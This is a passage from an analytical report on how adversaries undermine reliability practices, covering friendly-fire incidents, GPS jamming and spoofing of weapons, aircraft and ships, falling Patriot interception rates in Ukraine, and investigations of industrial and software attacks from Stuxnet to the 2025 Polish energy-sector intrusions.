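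On 4 December, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) quotes a preliminary finding that another American aircraft had wrongly targeted the jet after a series of Iranian drone and missile threats. The military has not publicly established whether a weapon hit the jet.

Friendly fire's share of losses again depends on which aircraft are counted. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged, including drones. Friendly fire accounts for three of these, or 4%, but for three of the four F-15Es destroyed. These incidents show that friendly fire still happens with modern equipment, but without full findings on their causes, it is hard to tell which safeguard failed.

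### Faults built in years earlier

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that high-reliability theory and normal accident theory both begin their analysis too late, after a military has put its software into service. Contractors often write this software in a fixed sequence of stages and hear from the people who will use it only near the end, when redesign is expensive. Ding expects this to produce confusing displays, hidden weaknesses and known faults that nobody fixes. According to one study he cites, 70% to 90% of safety-relevant decisions are made during the concept stage.

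Poor design partly explains the Vincennes accident. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded accurate data, but the large screens the captain relied on could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended better displays. Design does not explain why the adviser failed to check the correct altitude on the console in front of him. Poor design better explains the Patriot accidents, because the system's automatic mode gave operators few chances to intervene. However, the Army knew of this weakness and chose to rely on that mode anyway.

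The Gettysburg shootdown happened after the cases Ding studied, so it provides a further test of Ding's theory. The ship was the first cruiser of its class to complete a deep modernization, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. A Navy official said the software problem affecting IFF existed across the fleet, and the Navy has spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown. These facts support the theory. But more than 30 American warships took part in the fighting, so a fault common to the fleet cannot by itself explain why this ship fired at friendly jets that night. The cruiser's long separation from the group and its crew's ignorance of the fault help explain why. The Stark fits Ding's theory worst, because its main problems were an empty post, weapons on standby and a watch that did not expect an attack.

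The cause Ding identifies can also combine with the effect of an adversary. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. Its software lost precision the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they doubted crews would run the system that long without restarting it. A crew expecting missiles at any hour has good reason to keep the system running. The contractor had created the fault years earlier, and the threat then changed the operational profile enough to expose it.

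### Accidents without a comparison group

Investigators studied these events because they went badly, which makes it hard to tell causes from ordinary conditions. If 30 ships have the same IFF fault and one shoots down a friendly aircraft, the accident report will mention the fault, but nobody will write a report about the other 29 ships. Fear, fatigue and haste may also be common on nights when crews identify every aircraft correctly. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times before the Gettysburg fired, and a study of those encounters might find many crews who coped with the same problems.

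The Sides and the Vincennes are the closest comparison, since both tracked the same airliner at the same time. But they had different equipment, crews and captains, and only the Vincennes was in a gun battle. The Truman's collision was also a serious error, and it happened when nobody was attacking, so the threat may not account for all of the group's mistakes. None of the investigations measures how often the same crews misidentified aircraft when they did not expect an attack, so they can show how expectation and time pressure contributed to particular errors, but not how much a threat raises the error rate.

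## Records of weapons, aircraft and ships under jamming and false signals

An accident report usually covers a single event, but armies fire guided weapons by the thousand and sometimes count the hits. Those counts can be used to compare how well a weapon worked before and after the opponent adapted, although most of the people who publish them have a stake in the war. Airlines and shipping companies now keep counts too, because the same interference affects their aircraft and ships.

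### How satellite navigation works and fails

A GPS receiver finds its position by timing radio signals from satellites about 20,000 km up. Each satellite broadcasts where it is and when it sent the signal. If the signal from one satellite appears to take time t to arrive, then

c × t = distance to that satellite + c × b

where c is the speed of light and b is the error in the receiver's own cheap clock. The receiver has to solve for three coordinates and b, so it needs at least four satellites. Light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a tiny error in timing becomes a large error in position.

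The satellite signals reach the ground at only about 10^-16 watts. A one-watt transmitter ten kilometres away with a clear line of sight delivers about 16,000 times as much power. A receiver can detect a known pattern in noise stronger than the pattern itself, but an ordinary receiver cannot find the satellites through that much noise. Drowning out a signal in this way is called jamming. Hills and the horizon shield a truck from distant jammers, but an airliner at cruising height is in view of transmitters up to about 400 km away.

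A jammed receiver usually reports that it has no position. Spoofing is more dangerous because the receiver keeps reporting positions, but they are wrong. Civil satellite signals follow a published format, and most carry no proof of where they came from, so a slightly stronger imitation can capture a receiver. Carrying a second receiver does not help much because both will pick up the same false signals and show the same wrong position. This violates the assumptions that safeguards fail independently (assumption 2) and that instruments give true readings (assumption 3).

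### Guided shells

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that uses GPS to steer itself to a set of coordinates. The US Army tested a new version in the Arizona desert in early 2014. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees such tests, put its reliability at 97%, above the required 90%.

Ukrainian researchers collected results for nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. According to Kyiv Post, 55% of the shells hit their targets in January 2023. TurDef, a defence news site, reports that the rate fell below 10% over the next few months. Observers watched where the shells landed, and the researchers attributed the decline to Russian jamming.

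The useful comparison for Excalibur is between 55% and less than 10%, since both are hit rates from the same war. The 97% figure isn't comparable because it is the test office's estimate of how often the shell works as designed, and a shell can work as designed and still miss a target that has moved. At a 55% hit rate, three shells give a better than 90% chance of at least one hit, if each shell's result is independent of the others. At 10%, the same chance takes 22 shells. Even 22 is optimistic, because a jammer near the target affects every shell in the salvo, so the results aren't independent.

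The four articles provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they all rely on a handful of secret documents and the officials who discussed them. The Japan Times (2024) carried a New York Times report on two confidential Ukrainian studies, one of which the New York paper had seen. The report added that the GLSDB, a ground-launched guided bomb, had also done well at first and then lost effectiveness. The Sun Journal reprinted a Washington Post report, which was based on Ukrainian officials and internal assessments and also covered rockets from the HIMARS launcher. Kyiv Post and TurDef retell the findings of the New York Times and the Washington Post.

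A fall this steep in a few months, in weapons that share a dependence on GPS, is difficult to explain without jamming. However, nobody fired a comparison group of shells out of reach of the jammers, and gunners may have moved on to harder targets as the easy ones disappeared. Ukrainian officers also had some reason to exaggerate the problem, since they wanted better weapons. This is a weaker reason for caution because, according to Ukrainian officials, their complaint led Washington to stop sending Excalibur shells.

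### Drones on a cable

An enemy can jam both a small drone's radio link to its pilot and the signals it uses to find its position. In 2023, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. In early 2025, they estimated that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the stretch of front and the pilot's skill. These figures include drones lost to gunfire, faults and pilots' mistakes, so they are an upper limit on the effect of jamming.

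Both armies responded by replacing the radio link with a thin fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2025), who reports to the US Congress on American aid to Ukraine, says Russia expanded its use of these drones against Ukrainian supply routes in spring 2025. The spool adds weight and limits range, and the cable can snag or break, but no jammer can interrupt the signal inside it. An army's measurements of how well its jammers stopped radio-controlled drones would therefore not apply to fibre-optic ones.

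### Patriot against missiles that manoeuvre

Ukraine's main defence against ballistic missiles is Patriot, the American system that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. According to Defense One (2024), Patriot batteries shot down all of the more than 30 ballistic missiles that Russia fired at Kyiv in the summer of 2023.

Patriot's software predicts where an incoming missile will be and sends an interceptor to that point. In May 2025 the Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said that Russia's improved missiles manoeuvre during their descent, which makes the point harder to predict. TWZ's *Ukraine's Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* adds that, according to Ihnat, the missiles also carry decoys that confuse radar. American defence intelligence confirmed to the Special Inspector General that Ukraine was struggling to use Patriot consistently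 because of such changes. On 28 June 2025 Ukraine shot down one of seven ballistic missiles. On 9 July it stopped seven of 13 missiles but 711 of 728 drones.

Ukraine's Air Force reports most of the interceptions behind these figures. It has reasons both to make its defences look effective and to show allies that it needs more interceptors. RUSI's *Iskander* (2025) uses a researcher's database of Russian strikes. Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (2026) covers July 2026 and is part of a monthly series co-published by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation. The most recent figures, in NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026), depend on an outside group's estimate of launches, because the Air Force has not disclosed the total.

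| Period | Ballistic missiles intercepted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023, Kyiv only | All of more than 30 | 100% | Defense One |
| January to May 2025 | 20 of 128 | 16% | RUSI |
| June to September 2025 | 67 of 179 | 37% | RUSI |
| 1 to 24 October 2025 | 14 of 78 | 18% | RUSI |
| January to March 2026 | Rate only | 37% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| April 2026 | Rate only | 17% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
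| June 2026 | Rate only; 94 launched | 41% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| July 2026 | Rate only; 123 launched | 28% | Welsch |
| September to November 2026 | 26 of an estimated 331 | 8% | NV |

The first row is not directly comparable with the rest because it covers a city with Patriot batteries, whereas the others cover the whole country. RUSI credits Ukraine with only six batteries, and many missiles hit places that no Patriot was protecting. RUSI also looked at places known to have a Patriot, such as Kyiv and Odesa, and still found a downward trend.

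Even within one period, the average interception rate is a poor guide to the next attack. Ukraine intercepted no ballistic missiles in 36 of the 50 attacks between June and September 2025, and made 52 of its 67 interceptions in six attacks. Monthly rates therefore vary widely. Forces News' *Patriot-proof* reports a fall from 37% in August 2025 to 6% in September, while the Konrad Adenauer Foundation gives 44% for the same August. Russia launched only about 50 ballistic missiles that month, so one night's results could shift the rate by many percentage points.

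Combining the interception rates of different missile types also distorts the record. *Breaking Down Russian Missile Salvos*, a statistical analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that a missile's type and speed best explained whether defenders stopped it. Between June and July 2026, the interception rate fell from 79% to 68% for cruise missiles, which fly more slowly, and from 41% to 28% for ballistic missiles. Because Russia also tripled its use of cruise missiles, which are easier to intercept, the combined rate fell only from 59% to 55%, which hid most of the decline.

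### Adaptation or empty launchers

Russia does not appear to have permanently beaten the defence in 2025, since the rate in the table recovered to 37% in early 2026 and 41% in June, against missiles that could already manoeuvre. The supply of interceptors explains some of these swings better than a lasting Russian advantage does. The foundation's monitor suggests that an interceptor delivery may have helped in January, and it links the drop in April to shortages after the war with Iran, in which the United States and others used more than 1,000 Patriot interceptors. The Lead Inspector General (2026) reports that Ukraine kept high interception rates against drones and cruise missiles in the second quarter but was seriously short of munitions against ballistic missiles.

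By autumn 2026 the shortage of interceptors alone could account for nearly all the missiles that got through. President Zelenskyy said Ukraine was receiving only 12 Patriot interceptors a month, while Russia was launching an estimated 331 missiles in 83 days, or about 120 a month. If Ukraine had no other stocks and every interceptor destroyed a missile, it would still have stopped only 10%. The measured rate was 8%, which is almost no evidence of how well Patriot copes with a missile that manoeuvres. *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?* (Axe, 2026) gives a rate of 7% for October. *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) includes in that total 11 ballistic missiles of the two types that Ihnat had discussed.

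The Russian changes probably did contribute to the decline in 2025. RUSI considers three explanations. Russia may be firing the missiles on a steeper path, so they come down faster. The aerodynamic force available for turning grows with the square of speed, so a missile going twice as fast could turn with four times the force. Russia may also have improved the decoys, which would fit reports of a software upgrade. Or it may be overwhelming the defenders with large salvos, but RUSI finds this unconvincing because Ukraine seems to do better against larger groups of these missiles. Welsch reports that Russia has since made the final approach considerably steeper. Nobody outside the two militaries can say how much each change contributed.

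### The Bekaa Valley, 1982

An opponent can also exploit a defence's set procedures, which Scharre calls behavioral hacking. In the October 1973 war, Arab air defences helped destroy about 100 Israeli aircraft in less than three weeks. Syria therefore had good reason to trust the same kinds of missile when it moved batteries into Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in 1981. Many stayed in the same positions for months, and Israeli drones photographed them.

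On 9 June 1982, Israel sent unmanned decoys over Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. The decoys looked like attacking aircraft on radar, and the Syrian missile crews responded as they had trained to, by switching on their radars and, in many cases, firing. A working radar reveals its position and frequency, and a battery that has just fired must reload. Israel then attacked with artillery, aircraft and missiles that home in on radars. By its own count, it destroyed 17 of 19 missile batteries within hours and lost no aircraft to them.

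The broad outline of this result is not in dispute, though Israel had obvious reasons to publicize it. The crews failed largely because they were consistent, the quality that Schulman's reliable organizations aim for. Jamming, surprise and better aircraft also contributed.

Missile crews can make themselves less predictable, but a battery that keeps its radar off to survive does not protect much during that time. In 1999 Serbian missile crews kept their radars off for most of NATO's air campaign and moved often. Most of their mobile batteries survived, but they shot down only two NATO combat aircraft.

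### How a reliability figure goes out of date

All these cases follow the same cycle. One side introduces a weapon or defence that works well. The other side watches it in use, finds what it depends on, and interferes with that. The first side then changes the equipment or gives it up. When Russia learned to jam American guided bombs dropped from aircraft, the manufacturer issued a fix, and Ukraine kept using the bombs. Ukraine also learned to jam the navigation of Russia's Kinzhal missiles, and Welsch describes them missing by a wide margin.

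Defenders also recover lost effectiveness. Ukraine's interception rate for long-range drones fell from 98% in February 2025 to as low as 80% in October, according to Unmanned Airspace, and recovered to about 90% by June 2026. It slipped to 87% in July as Russia brought in more jet-powered drones, some roughly three times faster. RUSI notes that Patriot is much better than the version that performed poorly in 1991, partly because engineers studied that failure.

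Each use of a weapon in a war gives the opponent another chance to study it, as TWZ points out about Patriot. This undermines the assumption that the past record predicts the future (assumption 4) in a way that ordinary wear does not, because an engineer can usually measure how fast a part wears out and replace it in time.

Suppose an army fires 1,000 shells with a 55% hit rate and then, after the enemy adapts, another 1,000 with a 10% hit rate. The full record shows 650 hits from 2,000 shells, or 32.5%. Standard methods give a margin of error of about two percentage points, although the true rate was well above that range before the change and well below it afterward. If the army instead uses only the results since the change, and has five hits from 50 shells, the margin of error extends from about 3% to 22%. The enemy may adapt again before the army has fired enough shells to narrow that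 range.

A reliability figure measured against an adversary should therefore include the date and what the adversary was doing at the time. It is still useful within those limits. Ukrainian gunners in February 2023 were right to trust a shell that had hit more than half its targets in January, but they needed to keep tracking its hit rate.

### Interference with civil aircraft and ships

Most civil crews who lose GPS to jamming are not its target. American commanders told the Special Inspector General that Russia was increasingly jamming navigation signals along its borders, probably in part to protect its own forces, and that the jamming had significantly harmed commercial air and sea traffic around the Baltic. They thought the increase there was also likely a response to the Baltic states' support for Ukraine.

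The counts are large, but they measure different things:

- The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted about 430,000 incidents of jamming and spoofing in 2024, up from 260,000 in 2023. These are events that airlines recorded, and more airlines sharing data would raise the total even if nothing else changed.
- Six countries around the Baltic told the UN's aviation agency that nearly 123,000 flights had met interference in the first four months of 2025. In April it affected 27% of flights in the region. The six governments were complaining about Russia and had an interest in a high figure, but this count has a denominator.
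- OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight dispatchers, estimated in September 2024 that spoofing had grown from about 300 flights a day in January to 1,500 in August. It drew partly on reports from its members.
- During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the maritime data company Windward counted about 970 ships a day with disrupted signals in and around the Gulf. Windward sells tracking services, and it detects interference from the positions that ships broadcast, so it can miss a ship whose crew have lost GPS but whose broadcasts look normal.

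In these totals, an airliner that loses GPS for two minutes over the sea counts the same as one that receives a false position near mountains, so none of them shows how many crews were in danger.

### From a false position to a false warning

Spoofing is worse than jamming in a cockpit because several instruments use the same false position. For example, a ground transmitter imitating GPS satellites could cause the receivers on an airliner cruising over the eastern Mediterranean to place it at an airport in Lebanon. The aircraft's clock may also jump. The navigation computer compares GPS with other sources, but on some aircraft it gives GPS enough weight that the false signals move the aircraft's symbol on the map.

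The terrain warning system also depends on the false position. It compares the aircraft's position, height and flight path with a stored map of the ground, and warns the crew if they are about to hit something. With a false position, and sometimes a false height, it can wrongly detect terrain ahead and sound a "pull up" warning when the aircraft is miles above the sea. The corruption can also last after the aircraft leaves the area and cause a second false warning hours later, during the approach to an airport where nobody is spoofing signals.

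Pilots train to obey a terrain warning at once, with full power and the nose up, unless they can plainly see that there is no danger. The rule exists because crews who stopped to check have flown into mountains. In May 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight hit Mount Salak in Indonesia, killing all 45 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that the system had warned the crew 38 seconds before impact. Nobody had spoofed its signals, but the captain believed there was a fault in its map and switched the warning off. According to the investigators' simulations, the crew could have avoided the mountain by acting within 24 seconds of the first warning.

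Spoofing gives every crew such an explanation. The equipment detects mountains as well as before, but if most of its warnings are now false, pilots may come to dismiss them, as the officers at Y-12 dismissed their alarms. OPSGROUP considered this effect on terrain warnings one of the most serious consequences of spoofing.

Obeying every terrain warning can also be dangerous, because a sudden climb from cruising height can bring an aircraft close to its performance limits or into the path of another flying 1,000 feet above. Airlines therefore tell crews when they may disregard a warning, for instance when they are far higher than any terrain in the region, and when to switch off the part of the system that relies on GPS. A simpler part, which uses a radio altimeter to measure height above the ground directly, keeps working. These instructions are sensible, but they require crews to judge whether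 to obey a warning instead of responding automatically. That is hardest during a night approach among hills, when crews have the least time.

### Two tankers and a cruise ship

On 17 June 2025, during the period that Windward measured, the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided and caught fire off the United Arab Emirates. Many commentators suspected interference because Front Eagle had been broadcasting impossible positions in the days before. The Emirati energy ministry preliminarily found that one of the ships had made a navigational misjudgement. Both explanations may be true, since crews who cannot trust their displays have more chances to misjudge. But interference affected nearly 1,000 ships every day, so a ship that collided there was quite likely to have experienced it, whether or not it contributed to the collision. In May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near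 Jeddah in the Red Sea, and analysts blamed spoofing, citing the ship's recorded track.

The best investigated case of a ship following a false position involved no adversary. In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, with 1,509 people on board, ran aground off Nantucket, Massachusetts, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The cable to its GPS antenna had come loose within an hour of the ship leaving Bermuda. The receiver began estimating the position from speed and heading alone, and showed this only in small letters on its display. The autopilot steered by the estimate for more than a day while wind and current pushed the ship sideways.

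The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the watch officers had relied too heavily on the automated bridge. A second radio navigation system, Loran-C, was working and would have shown the error, but they did not check it. One officer expected a buoy at a certain time, found an object on the radar in about the right place, and took it for the buoy. Another did not see the next buoy but reported that he had. Using independent instruments only to confirm the GPS position, as these officers did, would also make a crew easier to spoof.

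### Why almost all of them arrive

Crews who do cross-check their GPS position can use several other sources. Airliners carry inertial systems, which track movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers. These drift by roughly a nautical mile an hour, but nobody can jam them from outside. Radio beacons on the ground also provide positions, most large airports have a radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway, and controllers can follow an aircraft on radar and tell its pilots where they are. Ships' crews can use radar and depth sounders, and can look outside. Many crews now switch off GPS inputs before they enter a region known for spoofing, so that a false position does not corrupt the other systems.

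Nearly all the flights in these counts landed normally, and investigators have not publicly blamed any airline crash on spoofing alone. But in December 2024, the crew of an Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost GPS during jamming near Grozny in Russia and could not land there. Russian air defences then damaged the aircraft, and it crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. The missile fire was the main cause, but widespread jamming is often a sign that air defences are active nearby.

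By the usual formula for tests with no failures, 123,000 affected Baltic flights without a crash caused by interference give 95% confidence that the risk of such a crash is below about one in 41,000 per affected flight. Airlines worldwide have a fatal accident only about once in several million flights, so the Baltic figures alone cannot show that affected flights are as safe as others. As far as anyone knows, this interference was also not intended to make an airliner crash, whereas an attacker who wanted a crash would choose the airport, the weather and the time (assumption 1).

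The safe outcomes also depend on equipment that airports may be tempted to remove because GPS is cheaper. Tartu airport in Estonia relied on satellite navigation for its approaches. In April 2024, two Finnair flights from Helsinki to Tartu lost GPS on the way and had to turn back. Stopping was safe because they had somewhere to return to (assumption 8), but Finnair then suspended the route for a month, until the airport had an approach that used ground beacons.

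## Investigations of attacks on industrial, power and software systems

Most ships and airliners that lose GPS are bystanders to a conflict, but attackers who break into a power company or a software project have chosen that target and often spend months learning how its staff keep it running. Investigators can sometimes recover the attackers' programs and logs of their activity, which show in detail how an adversary gets around a reliability practice or exploits it. The record is incomplete because attackers delete logs and many victims never publish what happened.

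### False readings at a uranium plant

In June 2010 an antivirus company in Belarus examined an Iranian customer's computers, which kept restarting, and found the program that researchers later named Stuxnet. Stuxnet targeted the plant at Natanz where Iran enriched uranium in gas centrifuges, which spin so fast that a wrong speed or pressure can wreck them.

Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, analysed the code for three years and described it in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). An early version of the code recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise. The recording went to both the operators and the automatic controls that should have reacted. Watching the screens closely could not help, because every screen drew on the same false data (assumption 3). The operators needed a gauge that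 bypassed the infected controllers, much as the officers of the Royal Majesty needed to check their second radio system.

The plant's tolerance of breakdowns also helped to hide the damage. Iran's centrifuges were unreliable, and its engineers had built a system that isolated failing machines so that the rest could keep running. If a tenth of 9,000 machines break in an ordinary year, staff replace about 75 a month and could mistake another 20 failures for ordinary breakdowns.

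Researchers had copies of the code, so they are very sure what it did, but they are less sure how much it destroyed. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, used international inspectors' records to estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, but nobody outside Iran knows how many would have failed without the attack. Journalists traced the operation to the United States and Israel, which have not officially admitted it.

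### A blackout and the means of ending it

On 23 December 2015, attackers who had taken over control-room computers at three Ukrainian power distribution companies opened circuit breakers remotely. Operators at one company in western Ukraine watched the attackers move the cursor across a screen to do it. About 225,000 customers lost electricity, some for up to six hours.

The companies had several ways to recover from a fault, and the attackers had prepared for most of them. They damaged the devices that carried commands to substations, so operators could not close the breakers again remotely. They wiped computers and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. They also flooded a call centre with calls, which kept customers from reporting outages. A storm would be very unlikely to disable all of these at once, but the attackers had spent months inside the networks and could plan to do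 so (assumption 2).

The attackers could not stop technicians from driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The Ukrainian grid still had manual switches and people who knew how to use them, which some more automated utilities may lack. Commitment to resilience did work here, because manual switching was the one recovery method that did not depend on the network.

The blackout made it obvious that something was wrong. An American government team later interviewed staff at the companies but could not independently examine the technical evidence. The staff's accounts agreed, so the sequence of events is well established. In 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

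### Two shutdowns at a Saudi refinery

Many refineries have a safety system, separate from their ordinary controls, that shuts the process down when it detects a dangerous condition such as excessive pressure. At a refinery and petrochemical complex on the Saudi coast, each safety controller had three processors that ran the same program and compared results.

One Saturday in June 2017, a controller shut down part of the plant for no apparent reason. The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, examined the equipment, and the plant treated the shutdown as an equipment fault and restarted. Julian Gutmanis, who helped respond to the second shutdown, later described missed warnings, including antivirus alerts and unexplained remote connections. The attackers kept their access and continued developing their program for two more months.

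On 4 August six controllers shut down a larger part of the plant, and this time investigators found the program, now known as Triton. The security company FireEye concluded that the attackers' changes had failed a check between the processors, which put the controllers into their safe state. Redundancy exposed the attack only because the attackers had made a mistake, since a flawless program loaded into all three processors would have passed the check.

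Treating the first shutdown as an equipment fault was reasonable under assumption 1, that nobody chooses the failures. Someone who makes that diagnosis after every unexplained shutdown will nearly always be right, just as the officers at Y-12 were nearly always right to dismiss their alarms. Staff more preoccupied with failure might have considered an attack as a possible cause and found the intruders in June.

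The plant stopped safely both times (assumption 8), but the attackers were working on the equipment that makes stopping possible. FireEye thought the attackers had shut the plant down by accident while preparing to cause physical damage, since they already had easier ways to halt production. This is an inference, because they never carried out such a plan. In 2022 American prosecutors published charges against an employee of a Russian government research institute, which supports FireEye's earlier attribution of the attack to the same institute.

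### Trusted updates and a trusted contributor

Attackers can also reach their targets through software that the targets have good reason to trust. Attackers broke into the system that builds Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring program, and hid their code in updates that SolarWinds signed as genuine and began releasing in March 2020. About 18,000 customers installed a compromised update. The customers at risk were those who had followed the standard security advice to install signed updates promptly.

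The attackers went further into only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, which left fewer places where anyone might notice them. In December 2020, staff at FireEye, one of the victims, saw that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account. The employee knew nothing about it when asked, and the staff investigated and traced the intrusion to Orion.

Others had come close to discovering the attack months earlier. Wired reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department had noticed odd traffic from an Orion server in May 2020 and called in outside specialists, but neither they nor SolarWinds found the cause. There were warning signs (assumption 5), but the people who saw them did not know that others had seen something similar. Investigators recovered the code, so the evidence for what it did is strong. The US government attributes the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence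 service, but SolarWinds never established for certain how the attackers first got in.

The XZ Utils attack exploited trust in a person. XZ Utils is a free data-compression program that many versions of the Linux operating system include. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful work in 2021. Other accounts, possibly run by the same people, pressed the overworked maintainer to share control, and Jia Tan became a maintainer too. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have let the attackers take over affected computers through the program administrators use to log in remotely.

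Deference to expertise assumes that experts have good intentions (assumption 7), and Jia Tan had built a reputation as an expert over two years. Fault reporting also helped the attacker for a while. Testers reported errors that the hidden code caused, and Jia Tan used their reports to make the next release less conspicuous.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on database software, found the backdoor in March 2024. He was measuring the performance of a test machine when he noticed that remote logins used too much processor time and took about half a second longer than they should. He remembered an odd error from earlier tests, traced both problems to XZ Utils, and warned other developers. By then, only test versions and a few fast-updating versions of Linux had included the backdoor.

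As Weick and Sutcliffe recommend, Freund treated a tiny anomaly as a symptom instead of dismissing it as ordinary slowness. This counts in favour of reliability practices, because the attackers had deceived everyone whose job was to approve the code, and an outsider still found the backdoor because he was curious. Freund acknowledged that he was also lucky, since the backdoor happened to be slow and he was measuring performance at the time. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

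### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snow and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, a national incident response team, published its first findings a month later. According to its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the attackers damaged equipment that grid operators use to supervise the farms remotely. The farms kept generating electricity, but the operators lost contact with them.

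Much of this equipment still had its factory password. CERT Polska also found that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords at many sites, so a password stolen at one site could have given access to others. As in Ukraine, the attackers tried to delay recovery. They reset devices, changed the passwords, and gave the devices unreachable network addresses.

The attack on the farms also allows a small comparison, because the same attackers attacked the same kind of equipment with and without a safeguard. Where the local operating computer had its own password instead of the usual default, the attackers failed to guess it and the computer survived. CERT Polska does not give the number of such sites. The grid as a whole also had enough redundancy to stay stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating.

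At the large heating plant, decoy files prevented most of the damage. Nobody has a legitimate reason to alter these files, so security software raises an alarm and blocks any program that does. The plant's antivirus software did not recognize the attackers' data-destroying program, but the decoys halted it on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried a slightly altered version the same day and failed again. The decoys worked against both versions because they detect the damage, which is harder for an attacker to change than the program that causes it. However, the attackers also attacked server disks directly. Security software had flagged a probable attempt to steal passwords months earlier.

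CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes another attack that day, on a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. At about seven in the morning, a steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped. Contractors were doing maintenance, so the plant's staff assumed one of them had made a mistake, and the staff reported the stoppage "for informational purposes only". CERT Polska knew about the other attacks and started from the hypothesis that this was one too.

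The plant's staff began restoring equipment at about 7:30, but the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10. The staff reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded their programs from backups. This shortened the outage, and no customer lost heat, but it also erased the controllers' logs. Quick recovery from a peacetime fault does little harm beyond destroying some evidence about the cause, but during an attack, staff may need that evidence to tell whether the intruder has gone.

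The attackers had reached the heating plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile-phone network that the grid operator used to communicate with its sites. The operator required its own commands to travel over a simple, restricted link, and the wind farm complied. But nobody had set a requirement for the connection used to manage the farm's mobile router, and the attackers got in through that connection. Because the private network let any device contact any other, they could then reach a device at the heating plant that still had its factory password.

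Investigators needed more than three months to trace the attackers' route because the attackers had wrecked the device they came in through. CERT Polska reconstructed it from the phone company's logs, the plant's network records and login records that survived on the wind farm's router. It still doesn't know how the attackers learned that router's password.

The sequence of events is therefore more certain than who was responsible. CERT Polska matched the attackers' servers and traffic to a group that several security companies track. Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* links that group to Russia's security service, the FSB, but adds that other companies suspect Sandworm, a different Russian group.

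### How long the attackers stayed

Most of these attackers had been at work for months before anyone caught them.

| Attack | Earliest known activity | Discovery | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | November 2007, when a version was already circulating | June 2010 | Over two and a half years |
| Ukrainian grid | Spring 2015 | December 2015 | At least six months |
| Saudi refinery | 2014, in the company's office network | August 2017 | About three years |
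| SolarWinds | September 2019 | December 2020 | 15 months |
| XZ Utils | February 2024, first release with the backdoor | March 2024 | Five weeks |
| Large Polish heating plant | March 2025, if the same attackers were responsible | December 2025 | Nine months |
| Small Polish heating plant | 18 December 2025 | 29 December 2025 | 11 days |

During most of these intervals, the organizations recorded no incidents. A manager at the Saudi refinery who counted incident-free months in early 2017 would have grown more confident while the attackers were learning how the plant worked (assumption 4). In Ukraine and at the small Polish plant, only the damage revealed the attack, so a more patient attacker could have stayed longer. The table also omits undiscovered attacks, which may well have lasted longer.

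### A secret that leaked before the fix

An organization that finds a weakness before attackers do has to tell the people who can fix it without alerting anyone who would exploit it. The maintainers of the programming language PHP faced this problem in 2026. About 70% of websites whose server-side language is known use PHP, according to Poireault (2026) in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*.

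The security company Quarkslab audited PHP's code in 2024 and found 27 vulnerabilities but still judged the code positively, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) reports that a limited budget narrowed the audit's focus.

In 2024, the maintainers already knew about one of the two serious flaws of 2026. Greig (2026) recounts in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that they knew of no way to take over a server with it, and that each possible fix risked breaking other software or causing new problems. They made decisions by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. Such caution suits a fault that only chance can trigger, but an attacker can keep looking for an exploit that nobody has found yet.

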